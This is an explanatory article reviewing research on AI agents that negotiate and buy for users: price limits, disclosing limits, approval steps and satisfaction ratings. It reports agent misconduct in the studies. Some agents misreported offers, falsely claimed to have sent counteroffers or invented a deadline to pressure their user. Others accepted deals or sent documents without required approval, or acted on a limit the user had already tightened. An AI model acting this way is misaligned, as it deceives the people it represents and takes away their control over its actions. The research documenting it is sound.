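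Suppose Joan were buying the car and wrote only, "Don't pay more than $22,000." Her agent could obey her by paying $18,100 or $21,900. A fuller prompt might add a plan, telling the agent to open at $18,500, make smaller concessions as it goes, settle near $20,000 if time is running out, and walk away above $22,000. Imas and colleagues asked participants for a "strategic playbook" that would work in various situations, and showed them examples of good and bad ones.

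The wording made a large difference. Since each agent met many opponents, the researchers could separate the effect of its prompt from the effect of its opponents. According to eLLMo, who had written the two prompts explained about 73% of the variation in how the agents divided the money. Imas and colleagues also converted the prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and these explained 63% of the variation. But an embedding can predict a good result without showing which sentence produced it, so Joan can't learn what to write from this finding.

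*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition, inspired by Robert Axelrod's 1980s tournaments on cooperation, in which participants wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents. They practised by having their agents haggle over a used lamp. MIT Sloan quotes Michelle Vaccaro, the study's lead author, as saying that "cold or ruthless" agents tended to perform worse and that warmth helped. Warmth may not explain the difference, because people who thought to ask for it may have written better prompts in other ways too. But the finding makes sense when walking away leaves both sides with nothing. An agent that saves an extra $500 on each car it buys will still do badly if it drives away too many sellers.

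Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues one's own objective. The prompts in their study clearly differed in quality, but this is weak evidence that people differ in fluency, because each person submitted only one prompt per role. Someone who happened on a good sentence looks the same as someone who would write a good prompt every time.

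Personal characteristics predicted about 17% of the variation, which is better evidence for a lasting skill, since luck should not depend on personality. The agents knew nothing about the people who wrote their instructions, so these differences must have reached them through the instructions themselves. Some differences were the reverse of those in human bargaining. eLLMo reports that women did worse than men when they sold the car themselves, but women's selling agents did better than men's.

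Skilled users may simply be more persistent. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which analyses people's conversations with AI systems, finds that fluent users argue with the system and refine its output until they get what they need, while less fluent users accept what it gives them. The practice runs in the car experiment let everyone refine their prompts before any money was at stake. A shopper whose agent buys something on its first attempt finds out how good her prompt was only after the purchase, if at all.

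### Describing a preference or showing it

Participants in the car experiment were assigned their preferences. In ordinary shopping, Joan has to convey her own, either by describing them or by letting the agent see her past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods, but it tested them with lotteries rather than price limits, so it is only indirect evidence about buying.

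The study used 267 adults in the United States. Each of them:

1. chose between two lotteries, 13 times
2. wrote a prompt describing how they make such choices, with their earlier choices still in view
3. decided whether an AI agent should act for them on the basis of the choices or the prompt
4. made 13 new choices of a similar kind.

Ellis and Huang then gave one AI agent a person's first 13 choices and another only the prompt. They counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly. The bonus depended on one randomly selected decision, which could be the person's own or an agent's, so people had a reason to take the prompt seriously.

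The agent given the past choices predicted 74% of the new ones correctly, and the agent given the prompt predicted 71%. Guessing would have got 50% right. The difference between the agents is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a question out of 13. More surprisingly, the first agent needed only two of a person's choices to predict as well as the agent given the prompt. The test favoured past choices somewhat, because most of the new questions were slight variations on the old ones.

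Words can express attitudes to risk, so language itself did not cause the trouble. When Ellis and Huang put an AI in the participants' position and had it write the prompts, agents that read those prompts predicted about as well as agents that saw the choices. Agents also predicted better from people's own prompts the more those prompts resembled the AI's.

Some preferences are especially hard to put into a sentence. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the standard theory of rational choice the preference should not flip. Many people's preferences do flip, a pattern named after the economist Maurice Allais. If this person writes "I like to play safe", the agent will get the second choice wrong, and if he writes "I go for the higher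 average", it will get the first wrong. Ellis and Huang found that people who showed this pattern more often were harder to predict by either method, but accuracy fell more with the prompts.

About half the participants conveyed their preferences better through choices and a quarter through prompts, while the two methods tied for the rest. Most participants handed the decisions to the agent they believed was better, but they picked the better one no more often than chance. The main results held when the researchers replaced Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.4, although Claude was more likely than GPT-5.4 to follow the prompt when the prompt and the choices conflicted.

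A shopping agent may still do better to ask Joan for her limit than to look at her last two purchases. A price limit is a single number, so it is much easier to state than an attitude to risk. Past purchases are also weaker evidence of a limit, because buying headphones for $130 shows only that she was willing to pay at least that much at the time.

The finding about AI-written prompts may be more useful to her. Her overall instructions are harder to state than the limit for one product, since they cover new and used pairs, delivery and how long she will wait. An agent could show her a few real listings, note which ones she would buy, and draft instructions such as "up to $150 new, up to $120 refurbished, nothing scratched." She would then only need to correct mistakes in the draft, such as a $120 limit that is too high, which doesn't require writing skill.

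### Sixty-nine employees and their belongings

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let agents buy and sell its employees' possessions for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the results. Sixty-nine people in the San Francisco office volunteered and received $100 each to spend. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Anthropic built each agent's prompt from the answers. After that, nobody could intervene in a negotiation or approve a deal.

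The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings, and the employees then met to exchange the goods. This makes the experiment one of the more realistic tests of delegated buying, although the volunteers were unusually comfortable with AI and traded with colleagues rather than strangers or companies trying to exploit them.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which the deals did not count. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two copies, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. Participants learned about this only after filling in a survey.

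| What Anthropic compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | about 2 more per person with Opus |
| Price received when selling the same item | $2.68 higher with Opus |
| Price paid when buying the same item | $2.45 lower with Opus |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher with Opus, not statistically significant |
| Average fairness rating of a deal | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

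A saving of $2.45 is substantial when the median price is $12. Anthropic notes that this figure may overstate how much Opus saved by bargaining, because the stronger agents might have picked better opportunities to begin with.

Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference to the car negotiations. This may not conflict with the result from Project Deal. If both sides receive the better model, neither gains an advantage, and the split between them can stay the same. Project Deal put strong and weak agents in the same market, where a strong agent could profit from a weak one.

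### Asking the agent to be tough

Some participants told Claude in the interview they wanted to seem nice to their colleagues, while others wanted it to bargain hard. One asked it to "negotiate hard and lowball at first." Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the participants who had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Sellers who told their agents to negotiate aggressively got about $6 more per item sold. But their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid.

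For sellers, the data are consistent with the prices people named mattering and the tone of their instructions not mattering, although people who named high prices may simply have owned better things. For buyers, the evidence is too imprecise to show whether tone matters. Agents with aggressive instructions paid 56 cents more on average, but the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a margin of error of nearly $4 in either direction. The experiment could have missed a saving of $3 per item from hard bargaining, which is more than buyers saved by using the stronger model.

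Anthropic acknowledges some tension with the car study, where prompts mattered a great deal. Part of the explanation may be that participants in Project Deal didn't write their own prompts. An interviewer asked everyone about prices and preferences, which may have evened out the differences in skill that Imas and colleagues measured. Dividing people into aggressive and not aggressive is also far cruder than comparing full negotiating instructions, because an instruction to "be tough" doesn't specify what to offer first or when to stop.

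### A bicycle and a snowboard

One participant, Rowan, wanted a bicycle and an agent that talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. The agent adopted that style, but its opening post also said it had up to $100 to spend. Everyone had received $100, so this may have been Rowan's total budget rather than the most Rowan would have paid for a bicycle. Either way, it was leakage, because it told sellers they had no need to ask for a low price.

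A colleague's agent then offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for around $75. Rowan's agent countered with $55, the seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled at $65. Rowan didn't end up paying the full $100, but the announcement could still have raised the price, since the seller's agent asked for $75 only after the post appeared.

In one of the parallel markets, a Haiku agent represented the same seller and sold Rowan the same bike for $38. If that agent respected the seller's minimum price, the minimum was $38 or less, and Rowan's agent paid at least $27 more than necessary in the $65 deal. We know of no instruction that Rowan's agent broke by doing so.

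Another employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Anthropic notes how accurately Claude modelled his taste, but the purchase was still a failure, because most people value a second identical snowboard much less than the first. Either the interview did not reveal that he owned one, or the agent did not use the information.

His case resembles Joan's when she forgets the shop, except that the alternative he overlooked was already in his home. A maximum price for "a snowboard" is based on the assumption that the buyer doesn't have one. Whether he has one is so obvious to him that he may not think to mention it. An agent can ask for prices in a short interview and still miss a fact that makes all of them wrong. He would have caught the error at once if the agent had asked him to confirm the purchase.

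### Advice, coaching and full delegation

Letting people approve or change an agent's decisions also has a drawback, because they sometimes reject good ones. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) measured this with 243 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The game assigned each player a private value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined.

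Every participant played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

- an Advisor suggested a move, which the player could use, change or ignore
- a Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted
- a Delegate made the move itself.

The same AI model powered all three, and players could decline its help on any turn. Afterwards, 44% of players said they preferred the game with the Advisor, and only 19% preferred the one with the Delegate. But the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the Delegate.

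The AI's proposals created more joint value than the players' own in all three games. But with the Advisor and the Coach, people altered or overrode the proposals, and the trades ended up closer to what humans would have done alone. Zhu and colleagues call this the "human filter". They suggest a veto window instead, in which the agent goes ahead unless its user objects in time.

Two features of the game limit how far its results apply to Joan. First, the researchers assigned the values, so a player who overrode the AI had little reason to think it had misunderstood what she wanted, whereas the man with the snowboard would have had an excellent reason. Second, the chip trades could make both sides better off, and the Delegate was good at finding such trades. Unassisted players earned 21.6% more when a counterpart used it. The evidence that the person using the Delegate benefited is weaker,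 and Zhu and colleagues call it only suggestive. When two sides willing to deal haggle over one pair of headphones, every dollar that Joan's agent saves her is a dollar less for the seller, so an agent that is good at finding trades that benefit both sides is not necessarily good at getting her a lower price.

Later in 2026, Pan, Lyu and colleagues examined a middle course in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, in which the agent bargains but can consult its user along the way. Another AI model played the user, so no people took part. Across seven negotiation games and eight models, the researchers compared agents that had only a written description of the user's preferences with agents that had to learn them by asking.

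The agents that could ask their users questions earned 13.7% more on average. The gain was 35.8% in a simple game with one buyer, one seller and one price, but only 1.4% in a used-car sale. When users talked with the agent at the start and then gave no further guidance, the gain was 7.0%. When they gave only stock replies from the beginning, such as "I'll leave it to you", there was no gain.

This suggests that a good opening interview can provide about half the benefit of having the user stay available. But the simulated user was given a precise statement of its preferences, while a real buyer may not have worked out her limit. Also, only one side had a user to consult. If both did, their gains might partly cancel out in a game where they divide a fixed sum.

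When agents consulted the users they represented, they behaved badly towards them in 14.3% of the games. Some misreported the other side's offer, and some claimed to have sent a counteroffer when they hadn't. One pressured its user by saying it would complete the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, though the game had no time limit. Pan and colleagues saw such behaviour even with users who gave only stock replies, so pushy or confused users were not the cause.

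An approval step protects Joan only if what the agent tells her is true. If the seller has come down to $130 and her agent reports $140, she may approve $140 because it is below her $150 limit. The shopping service would protect her better by showing her the seller's message next to the agent's summary.

### What satisfaction ratings can show

Most of Project Deal's participants seemed happy with their agents, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't notice. The price data are stronger evidence that these people got worse deals than the survey is that they didn't notice.

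The fairness scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so 4 was the fairest possible rating. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, averages could hide unfairness. Haiku's users would have paid too much when buying and received too little when selling, so the ratings of those deals would have fallen on opposite sides of 4 and cancelled out.

The participants could also compare more than an ordinary shopper can, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets and asked them to rank what their agents had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result. A split like that could easily arise by chance, but 28 people are also too few to reliably detect a moderate preference for Opus. The items also differed between markets, so a person might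 reasonably prefer an overpriced book they wanted to a well-priced lamp they didn't.

Ratings of individual deals also leave out deals that never happened, and Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. If a weak agent misses a bargain and then buys something else at an acceptable price, the survey records only the acceptable deal.

Suppose Joan's agent buys the headphones from the private seller for $140. She is pleased, because the shop charges $150 and the agent stayed within her limit. The seller would have taken $90, and a better agent might have paid $100, but she can't know that. She might rate either purchase six out of seven, because she compares the price with what she expected or was willing to pay. To judge the agent's skill, she would need to know how close it came to the lowest price the seller would accept.

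Her ratings would still reveal many problems, because she would notice a second pair of the same headphones, a price over her limit or rudeness to the seller. To find out whether agents are overpaying within their users' limits, a researcher has to assign both sides' limits, as Imas and colleagues did, or run the same market more than once. Joan could ask for a log of every offer her agent received and turned down. The log would show any bargain the agent passed up, but not the $90 that the seller never mentioned.

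## How well AI buyers respect a limit they are given

Researchers who assign each side a limit can measure losses that a satisfied user never notices. Suppose Joan wants a used camera and tells her agent it may pay up to $500, while the seller would accept $360 or more. The agent could breach her limit by paying $510. It could tell the seller that she would pay up to $500. It could agree to a high price too readily because her limit allows it. It could also miss a deal that suited both sides by rejecting $450 or haggling until the seller gives up.

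In the table, L is Joan's limit, c is the lowest price the seller would accept, and p is the price paid.

| Failure | Measure |
|---|---|
| Limit breach | deals with p above L, divided by all negotiations |
| Disclosure | negotiations in which the agent tells the seller L, divided by all negotiations |
| Early settlement | (p − c) ÷ (L − c), averaged over deals, which is the seller's share of the possible gain |
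| Missed deal | negotiations that end without a deal although L is above c, divided by all negotiations in which L is above c |

Early settlement is a matter of degree, so it is measured by the seller's share of the money rather than by the number of cases. A large share may only mean that the seller bargains well. To show that a high limit made the buyer careless, a researcher has to rerun the same negotiation with a different limit.

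An agent can cost Joan $100 without breaching her $500 limit. Suppose a careful agent would get the camera for $400, but hers starts by telling the seller it can go up to $500. The seller asks for $500 and won't move, and the agent accepts because the price is within its instructions. At $400, Joan would have gained $100, or 71% of the $140 she and the seller had to share. At $500 she gains nothing, just as if the agent had walked away. A test that counts only breaches would give both agents a perfect score.

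### Obeying a stated number

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an early test with nine models that have since been replaced by newer ones. (A different Zhu led the study of chip trading.) Buying agents haggled with selling agents over 50 products from a set of 100 real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had GPT-4o estimate. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation. The prompt told the buyer to get the lowest possible price and never exceed its budget.

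Each product came with five budgets, shown here for a Toyota Camry from the set.

| Budget level | Rule | Budget for the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of retail | $32,394.00 |
| Retail | the retail price | $26,995.00 |
| Middle | halfway between wholesale and retail | $24,295.50 |
| Wholesale | the wholesale cost | $21,596.00 |
| Low | 80% of wholesale | $17,276.80 |

At the lowest level, no price suits both sides, so the buyer should give up.

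The breach rate ranged from 0.36% of negotiations for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Chinese model. GPT-4o also read the transcripts to decide whether the two sides had agreed and at what price. Since 0.36% is about eight of 2,250 negotiations, a few misreadings could noticeably change the lowest rates.

No buyer breached a budget at or above the retail price, but the overall breach rates still include those easy cases. The five budget levels had equal numbers of negotiations, so leaving out the two highest raises Qwen2.5-7B's rate to about 20%. The same adjustment might explain why the paper's text puts GPT-3.5's breach rate above 10% while the table gives 6.25%, which becomes 10.4% over the three lower budgets. Another figure, almost 18.5%, is how often Qwen2.5-7B, acting as a seller, agreed to a price below wholesale cost when the buyer had the lowest budget. It is easy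 to mistake for the worst breach rate among buyers.

More recent models rarely breach a limit stated as a number. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model took part in 1,800 negotiations, half as the buyer and half as the seller. Its opponent was a program with fixed rules that the researchers knew and the agents did not. A language model put the program's offers into words but did not choose them.

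In a third of the negotiations, the buyer's limit was below the seller's minimum. The program the agent negotiated with never went past its limit, so the agent could reach a deal only by breaking its own. This happened once in 7,800 negotiations, with Qwen3.6-Plus as the agent.

Zhang and colleagues also report a broader measure, critical violations, which includes offers beyond the agent's limit that nobody accepted and illegal moves such as accepting before there is an offer. The rate was zero for seven models and at most 2.06% for the rest. Breaches by buyers alone must be rarer, because this rate also counts other violations.

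An agent that keeps to its limit may still fail to stop negotiating when it should. When no deal was possible, some agents ended nearly every negotiation themselves, while others did so as little as 6% of the time. The rest of the time, those agents stayed within their limit until the program walked away or the rounds ran out. Zhu and colleagues saw the same thing in weaker buyers, which kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price. If Joan can't get her camera for $500, such an agent wastes her time but doesn't overspend.

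### A budget above the shop price

With the high budget, four of the nine models that Zhu and colleagues tested as buyers sometimes paid more than the retail price, although they had been told what it was. The four were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Qwen2.5. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest breach rate of all.

When an agent pays $30,000 for the Camry, it doesn't count as a breach because the price is within 120% of retail. But if anyone can buy the car for $26,995, the agent has mistaken its user's budget for her limit.

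In the transcripts, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer answered, and the seller then aimed its price towards that figure. Zhu and colleagues say the buyers revealed their budgets despite an explicit instruction to keep them private. The prompt excerpt in the main text includes such an instruction, but the full prompt in the appendix tells the buyer only to keep its "internal thoughts or strategy" to itself. It is therefore unclear whether these agents ignored an instruction or never received it.

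Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had more to spend. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points lower at the highest budget than at the lowest. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents with generous budgets tend to accept the first price that falls within them. That seems likely, but part of the gap arises because low budgets require a discount. A buyer with $24,295.50 needs at least a 10% discount to buy the Camry within budget, so her completed purchases will show large discounts however badly her agent bargains. Comparing only the two highest budgets would be fairer, because neither requires a discount.

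If an agent bargains less hard once the price is under its limit, Joan has another reason to understate the limit or to give the agent a target price as well.

### Telling the seller

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) measured disclosure directly. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, takes its standards from the law on human agents, who owe the people they represent loyalty, obedience and confidentiality. It tests 17 models that anyone can download, each in 1,435 scenarios. In some the agent buys a car or a used item, and in others it negotiates a refund, a hospital bill or rent. The limit is therefore sometimes the least the user would accept rather than the most they would pay.

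The other side again follows fixed rules, but in this test its response depends on what the agent says. If the agent reveals its user's limit, the other side offers that figure and refuses to improve on it. This counts as disclosure only if the agent presents the figure as a limit, for instance by calling it the lowest amount its client can accept, rather than just proposing it as a price.

The models breached the limit in 1% to 26% of negotiations, and 15 of the 17 did so in 6% or fewer. They disclosed it in 2% to 80%. Every model but one disclosed the limit more often than it breached it. The exception was Qwen3.5-0.8B, the smallest model tested, which rarely disclosed the limit but breached it in about a quarter of its negotiations.

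One transcript shows how easily an agent can disclose a limit. A woman's agent was seeking a credit from her internet provider, and the least she would accept was $145. The company offered $140. The agent asked for $165 and added that she would have to file a formal complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The agent may have sounded firm, but it also revealed how little the company needed to pay. The company settled at $145. The agent was Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the model with the best overall score in the test.

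In one set of scenarios, the other side asked questions to find out the buyer's limit or private facts. Agents disclosed the limit only about one percentage point more often than they did to a cooperative counterpart. Most disclosures were apparently volunteered, so an agent that only resists such questions would still reveal a good deal.

To measure the effect of disclosing the limit, Liu added a sentence to the agent's first message that stated it, then reran the same scenarios. For a simple program that otherwise bargained carefully, the share of the achievable gain fell from 70% to zero, almost exactly what happened to Joan over the camera. Liu repeated this with two of the language models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B. Where both runs ended in a deal and the agent hadn't already disclosed the limit by itself, the added sentence reduced their share of the achievable gain by 30 and 32 percentage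 points.

These losses assume an opponent that exploits every disclosure perfectly. Liu notes that AI sellers often fail to use a limit they have learned, so a real loss could be smaller. It could also be larger, because the test doesn't count what an agent reveals through the pattern of its concessions, and a seller may also guess a limit from the way an agent describes its user.

The disclosure rates probably don't apply to the best commercial agents, because Liu tested no closed models from the leading companies and ran open models with their step-by-step reasoning off or set low.

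It is harder to stop an agent from revealing confidential information than to stop it from exceeding its user's price limit. Liu tried several remedies on Qwen3.5-9B, which revealed its user's limit or other confidential information in 54% of negotiations. A long list of secrecy instructions reduced this to 35%, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%. Separate code that checked each binding step cut limit breaches from 4% to about zero, but it didn't reduce disclosure because it didn't check the agent's messages.

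### Limits with a band for asking

Each of Liu's simulated users set two prices and wanted their agent to ask about anything in between. One of them, Ethan, had a hospital bill of $5,450. His agent could settle for $2,650 or less without asking, had to check with him about offers between $2,650 and $3,600, and could never go above $3,600.

Depending on the model, agents overstepped their authority in 2% to 23% of negotiations. They either accepted a price in the middle band without asking the user or sent the other side a document without the required approval. Asking was easy, because it used only one of the agent's ten turns and the simulated user always replied at once. A real user may be asleep or in a meeting, which would make going ahead without approval more understandable, but the agent would still be exceeding its authority.

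Some agents asked for approval of an amount that the other side had not offered. This happened in up to 7% of negotiations for most models and 27% for one. Such a request isn't always a lie, since the agent may be checking a counteroffer it plans to make.

In 30% of the situations, the user tightened the limit after the negotiation had begun. Of the agreements reached after the change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one, and another 2% met neither. If Joan found a second camera for $430 while her agent was bargaining, and told it to stop at $430 instead of $500, agents like these would sometimes still pay $450. eBay's rules also make it difficult for a bidder to lower a maximum once she has entered it, but she knows that, whereas an agent that accepts the new limit and then acts on the old one gives her no warning.

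### Settling early and missing deals

An agent that never breaches or discloses a limit may still bargain poorly. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between losing money by failing to reach a possible deal and losing it by agreeing to poor terms. The agent's overall share of the possible gain is the proportion of possible deals it reaches multiplied by the average share it keeps in each.

| Agent | Critical violations | Deals reached when possible | Share of gain kept per deal | Share of gain kept overall |
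|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 99.3% | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 99.2% | 61% | 61% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.06% | 99.9% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 52.2% | 36% | 19% |
| Program that concedes 30% of the remaining distance each time | 0% | 99.9% | 39% | 39% |

Applied to Joan's camera, these shares would mean paying about $402 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $427 with Doubao, both well below her limit.

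GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, never violated its limit but was by far the worst buyer. It missed almost half of the available deals and did poorly in those it made. The crude program in the last row, which only moves steadily towards its limit, earned twice as much. Someone choosing an agent by breach rate alone could easily pick the wrong one.

The seller's manner also affected the price. In some negotiations, the selling program's messages reflected how tough or accommodating it was, and in others they were neutral. All 13 models kept less of the gain when the messages reflected the seller's manner, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, even though the agents should have been able to use the extra information. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. An agent might do better if the part of it that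 chooses offers received only the seller's prices.

The models ranked in much the same order when the researchers reran the test with eleven of them, using descriptions and prices of real goods from Amazon. Claude Opus 4.6 kept 71% of the possible gain and GPT-4o-mini kept 9%. No agent made a deal where none should have been possible.

Joan can choose her own agent but not the seller's, and the seller's may matter more. When Zhu and colleagues kept GPT-3.5 as the seller and varied the buyer, the average discount changed by at most 2.6 percentage points. When they kept GPT-3.5 as the buyer and varied the seller, it changed by up to 14.9 points. The comparison rests on one weak model, but it suggests that a good buying agent cannot fully make up for a good selling agent.

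### Limits the agent has to work out

In the tests so far, the prompt stated the limit as a figure the agent could compare directly with the price. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied companies, whose limits are seldom that simple. A buyer negotiated with a supplier over how many units to order and what to pay in total. Each unit cost the supplier $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60 but didn't know exactly how many customers would come. The prompt instructed both sides to refuse any contract on which they expected to lose money, but it did not state the most the buyer could accept paying.

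Suppose a buyer expects demand of 40 units, give or take about 10, and orders 40 to resell at $60 each. If only 30 customers come, ten units go unsold, and the buyer can't make up for this when 50 come because it has only 40 to sell. With normally distributed demand, it sells about 36 units on average and takes in about $2,161, so paying more than that for the order loses money on average. An agent that assumes all 40 units will sell would calculate revenue of $2,400. If it paid $2,300, it would predict a $100 profit when the expected result is a $139 loss.

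Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The companies' best models never agreed to a contract that one side should have expected to lose money on. The mid-tier models did so in 0.6% of negotiations, and the three older or weaker models in 19.2%. Buyers made most of these errors, usually by paying more than they could expect to earn.

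GPT-4o-mini was the weakest of the nine. As a buyer, it accepted a losing contract in 33.9% of negotiations. Yet it exceeded its budget in only 0.36% of the negotiations that Zhu and colleagues ran, and it had no critical violations in TERMS-Bench. The three tests differ in many ways, but the most obvious explanation is that it could compare a price with a limit it was given but could not work out the limit itself. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they had models buy goods for resale and account for costs and overheads. GPT-4o-mini walked away 66% of the time, and about a third of the deals it closed lost money.

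A shopper's limit can also require some arithmetic. If Joan's $500 has to cover $20 for postage and 8% sales tax on the camera, the highest price her agent should accept is $444.44. An agent that accepts the seller's price of $460 because it is below $500 will spend $516.80. Current models are unlikely to get this sum wrong, but they may not do it at all. It is safer for the shopping service to calculate the total in ordinary code and have the agent compare that with the limit.

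The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations and obtained 95.4% of the available joint profit. Most of the shortfall came from contracts for the wrong quantity. Liang and Xu also report a loss of about 34% once they count delay, because agents took three rounds on average when in theory they should need only one or two. In their set-up, each extra round shrank a party's gain by 10% to 60%. That may be realistic if a manager has to sign off on every round, but it has little bearing on buying a camera, where two agents can exchange an offer and a reply in seconds.

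The buyer's share of the profit depended on which company had made the model. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. These shares don't show which model is the best buyer, because a high share can come from a soft seller as well as a tough buyer. Alibaba's top model was a soft seller, keeping only 27% of the profit when it sold to the top models of the other two companies.

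The instructions made a bigger difference than the choice of company. Each agent's prompt said how much each side would lose from delay. Buyers got 71% of the profit when they would lose little and the seller would lose a lot, and 40% in the reverse case. Liang and Xu note that whoever deploys an agent can set its patience to any level, regardless of what they would really lose by waiting. Joan could therefore tell her agent to bargain as if it could wait all week. In the experiment, though, both agents knew how patient the other was supposed to be. A seller who doesn't know that Joan's agent is patient has less reason to concede.

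### A limit that somebody else wrote

The researchers could count breaches exactly because they set the limits themselves. Zhu and colleagues calculated theirs from retail and wholesale prices, and a program generated Ethan's $3,600 limit. None of these users had to decide what a camera or a settled hospital bill was worth to them, so the results show how well an agent obeys a limit, not whether the limit was right.

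A test with one buyer and one seller would give Joan's agent full marks if it bought the camera at the seller's lowest price, $450, without revealing her limit. The agent would get full marks even if a shop in the next street sold the same camera for $430, because the test includes no other sellers.

In the second, the seller won't go below $510 but includes a lens that Joan had planned to buy separately for $80. The agent refuses, as instructed, and the test again records a success. Joan would have wanted to hear about that offer, but her instructions only covered a camera on its own.

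## How AI buyers fail when they infer the limit

A shopper who tells an agent "find me some decent headphones" hasn't given it a price limit. The agent can ask her for one, or guess one from her past purchases, how she describes herself, or what people in general seem to want.

### What past purchases can show

Joan bought a pair of headphones for $80 last spring and lost them. In the summer she saw the same model for $120 and turned it down. These choices show that her limit is at least $80 but below $120. Past behaviour seldom gives better evidence than this, and even this inference holds only if her alternatives have not changed.

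Perhaps the headphones were worth $200 to her, but on the day she refused to pay $120, a shop had them on sale for $115. Her limit with any other seller was then $115. If the shop has since raised its price back to $150, her limit is now $150, which is above the agent's range. An agent that stops at $120 will pass up a pair at $130 that she would gladly have bought. The lower bound can also be wrong. If the shop now sells the headphones for $70, she should no longer pay anyone $80.

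Most shopping histories put no upper bound on a person's price limit, because they list what she bought and leave out what she decided against. A browsing record might show that Joan looked at a $120 pair and left the page, but she may have disliked the colour or distrusted the seller. Ellis and Huang's agents could predict people's choices between lotteries from only two earlier choices, but the agents could see which lottery the person had rejected each time.

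An agent that has only Joan's purchase history may mistake the price she paid for the most she would pay, although that price also depended on the market. If she always waits for sales, her history might consist of headphones that cost $70 to $80. An agent that searches only below $80 will never tell her about an excellent pair at $95. It could also make the opposite mistake of assuming she is happy to pay $80, and spend that much when the same pair sells elsewhere for $60.

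Old records also mislead when the buyer's situation changes. Joan may have been a student when she spent $80 and may now earn a salary. Or she may already have replaced the lost pair, which would make another worth little to her, like the second snowboard an agent bought for one of Anthropic's employees.

Joan may have made some of the purchases for other people. If she once spent $250 on headphones for her brother's birthday, or bought a set for the office with her employer's money, the order history lists it like any other purchase. An agent that averages the $250 pair with the $80 pair gets $165, which isn't her limit for herself or for a gift.

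### Guessing from a description

People also describe themselves when they ask an agent for help, and the agent can guess their price limit from that description. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) studied how much of that guess reaches the seller.

In each trial, a buying agent talked for up to four turns with a selling agent that had five pairs of wireless headphones in stock, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. A third agent then read the conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. It saw any prices that came up in the conversation, but not the shop's price list.

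Alavi and Nozari gave half the buying agents a description of a customer but no dollar figure. One description was of a graduate student for whom every dollar mattered, and another was of a serious audiophile who had spent thousands on home equipment. The other half received a budget, strict instructions to keep it secret, and no description. The researchers matched each of the six descriptions to one of six budgets, from $50 to $500, and ran 60 conversations with each description and each budget.

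The researchers also tried two variations on the profiles. In one, another agent went through the finished conversations and removed the customer's job, hobbies, possessions and finances, leaving the questions about products and the reactions to prices. In the other, the researchers rewrote the profiles without words such as "budget", "afford" or "invest".

| Intended limit | Estimate from profile | Profile, personal details cut from conversation | Profile written without financial words | Secret budget |
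|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $88 | $91 | $142 | $111 |
| $100 | $104 | $112 | $130 | $155 |
| $150 | $163 | $173 | $171 | $185 |
| $200 | $260 | $241 | $215 | $185 |
| $300 | $377 | $366 | $236 | $211 |
| $500 | $510 | $486 | $520 | $222 |
| Slope | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.21 |

The slope is how many dollars the estimate rises, on average, when the intended limit rises by one dollar. It was 1.00 with profiles, so the estimates rose as much as the intended limits did, but only 0.21 with secret budgets. The agents with budgets mostly asked general questions about features, and the estimator guessed between $111 and $222 whatever the budget was.

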